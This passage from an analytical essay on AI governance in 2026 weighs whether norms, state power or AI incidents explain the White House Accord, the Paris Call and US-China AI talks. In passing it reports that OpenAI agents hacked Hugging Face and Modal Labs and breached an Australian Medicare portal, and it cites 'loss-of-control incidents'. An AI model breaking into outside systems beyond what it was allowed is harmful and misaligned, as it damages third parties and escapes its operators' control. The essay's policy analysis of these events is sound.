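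Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone are the most interesting signatories for norm theory, because none of them had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in its own name and none has a frontier company. They could be followers as Finnemore and Sikkink describe them, but they could also have signed to join a group that included OpenAI and Microsoft, or to gain a favor from France.

The Paris Call was only 24 days old when the American deadlines appeared, so it would be unfair to conclude from its lack of deadlines that it has failed. At the same age, the accord had no deadlines either, only a task force that had just adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The more important difference is that the accord had someone in charge who could call the companies back to a meeting, and the Paris Call still does not.

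### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

If state power explains the outcomes, an agreement between the United States and China should matter more than either of these texts. The two governments took a small practical step around Xi's visit in September 2026. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

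Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

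This is less than the two countries put in writing two years earlier. In November 2024, after President Biden met Xi in Lima, both governments published accounts affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is much broader because it covers all military decisions, but a critic trying to hold either government to it could quote only Bessent.

The talks are so far a poor test of the power explanation. Both leaders changed their tone, but no company or army is known to have changed its conduct as a result. The leaders' positions may not have changed, or the dialogue may need more time. The incident channel fits the incident explanation better, because it deals with the kind of event that had just alarmed people. Norm theory can explain the vocabulary. "Human control" had appeared for years in the work of the military AI summits and the UN, and even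 leaders who resist formal rules found it convenient to agree on.

### What the timing can show

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let a US government center test models before release |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs |
| July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic discloses four incidents, and Meta discloses one in August |
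| Late September | Xi visits Washington, and the United States announces the AI dialogue |
| September 29 | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| November 3 | Americans vote in the midterm elections |
| November 9 | Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Call |
| Later in November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |
| December 3 | The task force and the six companies set deadlines |

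The order of events can rule out some causes. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report made the accord look more necessary, but it can't have caused the accord, because Zuckerberg had already circulated the draft.

The sequence of events is much less useful for confirming causes. The accord came less than three weeks after Anthropic's latest disclosure, but this is weak evidence for the incident explanation because companies disclosed incidents every month from July to October. Almost any agreement signed in those months would have followed a disclosure within a few weeks, including one that governments had planned long before.

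Participants' stated reasons are better evidence, though they may be self-serving. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that the Hugging Face hack ignited the latest push for safety. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) cites the "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" in asking for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models. Microsoft had declined to sign the accord two months earlier, but probably not because it opposed outside checks.

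An OpenAI agent breached a portal of Australia's public health insurance system in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. By November it was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A government can respond only to the incidents it hears about, so companies have some control over when pressure from AI incidents begins.

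The American accord came five weeks before the midterms, when data centers had become unpopular in many communities. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Fear of the election result might explain the accord, and with that much domestic pressure, the accord can't count as evidence of a norm cascade.

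The administration added deadlines to the accord a month after the vote, which suggests that the accord was more than a campaign gesture. But the vote also created a new reason to add them. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of their agenda, according to its *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Companies that can point to auditors and board committees will be better able to argue against stricter laws. This would be true even if AI didn't decide the election, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that it mostly did not.

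At the December 3 meeting, officials and companies discussed weaknesses that AI companies had found in cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines could have resulted from that discovery, from the election or from officials carrying out the task force's charter. Judging how much each contributed would require drafts, internal messages or interviews with those involved.

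### Did earlier norm work supply the words and institutions?

The explanations can also work together. Earlier work on norms may have supplied words and institutions that governments used once power and incidents made them act. The political scientist John Kingdon made a similar argument in 1984 about American health and transport policy. Specialists develop proposals for years, and politicians adopt one when a problem and a change in politics open a "window" for it. On this view, the summits of 2023 and 2024 mattered even if they changed little at the time, because they determined which proposals were available in 2026.

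This combined view is attractive, but it can easily fit any outcome. Supporting it requires evidence that the 2026 agreements drew on the text, people or tests of earlier ones, and that governments would otherwise have acted differently.

The Paris Call borrows the most from earlier norm work. It builds explicitly on the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments, and gives the international network of safety institutes a role in making test results comparable. Five of its nine governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and four of them (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) have institutes in the network. The continuity is clear, but the Call is also the only text with no deadlines.

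The wording of the accord seems to come mainly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the act required American listed companies to maintain internal controls over their accounts, have an outside auditor assess them and put independent directors in charge of the audit. The accord applies nearly the same arrangement to AI models. Executives of large companies know that arrangement well and could have thought of it without a summit. Some of the accord's concerns, such as biological and chemical dangers, do appear in the companies' safety frameworks, but the companies had been writing about them before governments took them up.

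On the American side, there is little sign that the task force and the safety institute shared staff. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and once ran the agency that oversees company audits. The other officials Stan names at the December meeting are also senior political appointees, and none came from the American safety institute. Junior staff may have moved between the two, but the published accounts of the accord do not mention them.

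The evidence on testing is stronger. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute, was to lead the evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements with it in 2024, under Biden. So an administration with no attachment to the summits used a body the summits had helped create and a type of agreement that already existed.

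The courts may provide another example. According to Duball, lawyers suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack have cited California's law on frontier AI in arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defense. The lawsuit arose from an incident, but one of its arguments relies on a law that grew partly out of company promises.

None of this shows what would have happened without the earlier work, because similar texts may reflect a shared problem rather than influence. Independent auditors are an obvious idea for anyone who distrusts a company's account of itself, and governments had been considering them for some time. In mid-September, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* was already describing them as a key part of plans for frontier AI, and Illinois had made them compulsory from 2028.

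The choice of auditors will better indicate whether norms shaped the accord. Neither the companies' 2023 commitments nor the accord specifies who does the auditing, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). If the companies hire evaluators such as METR to run tests that the safety institutes developed, earlier norm work will have shaped what the accord does in practice. They could instead hire accounting firms to confirm that the right procedures exist on paper, which would also meet the December deadline.
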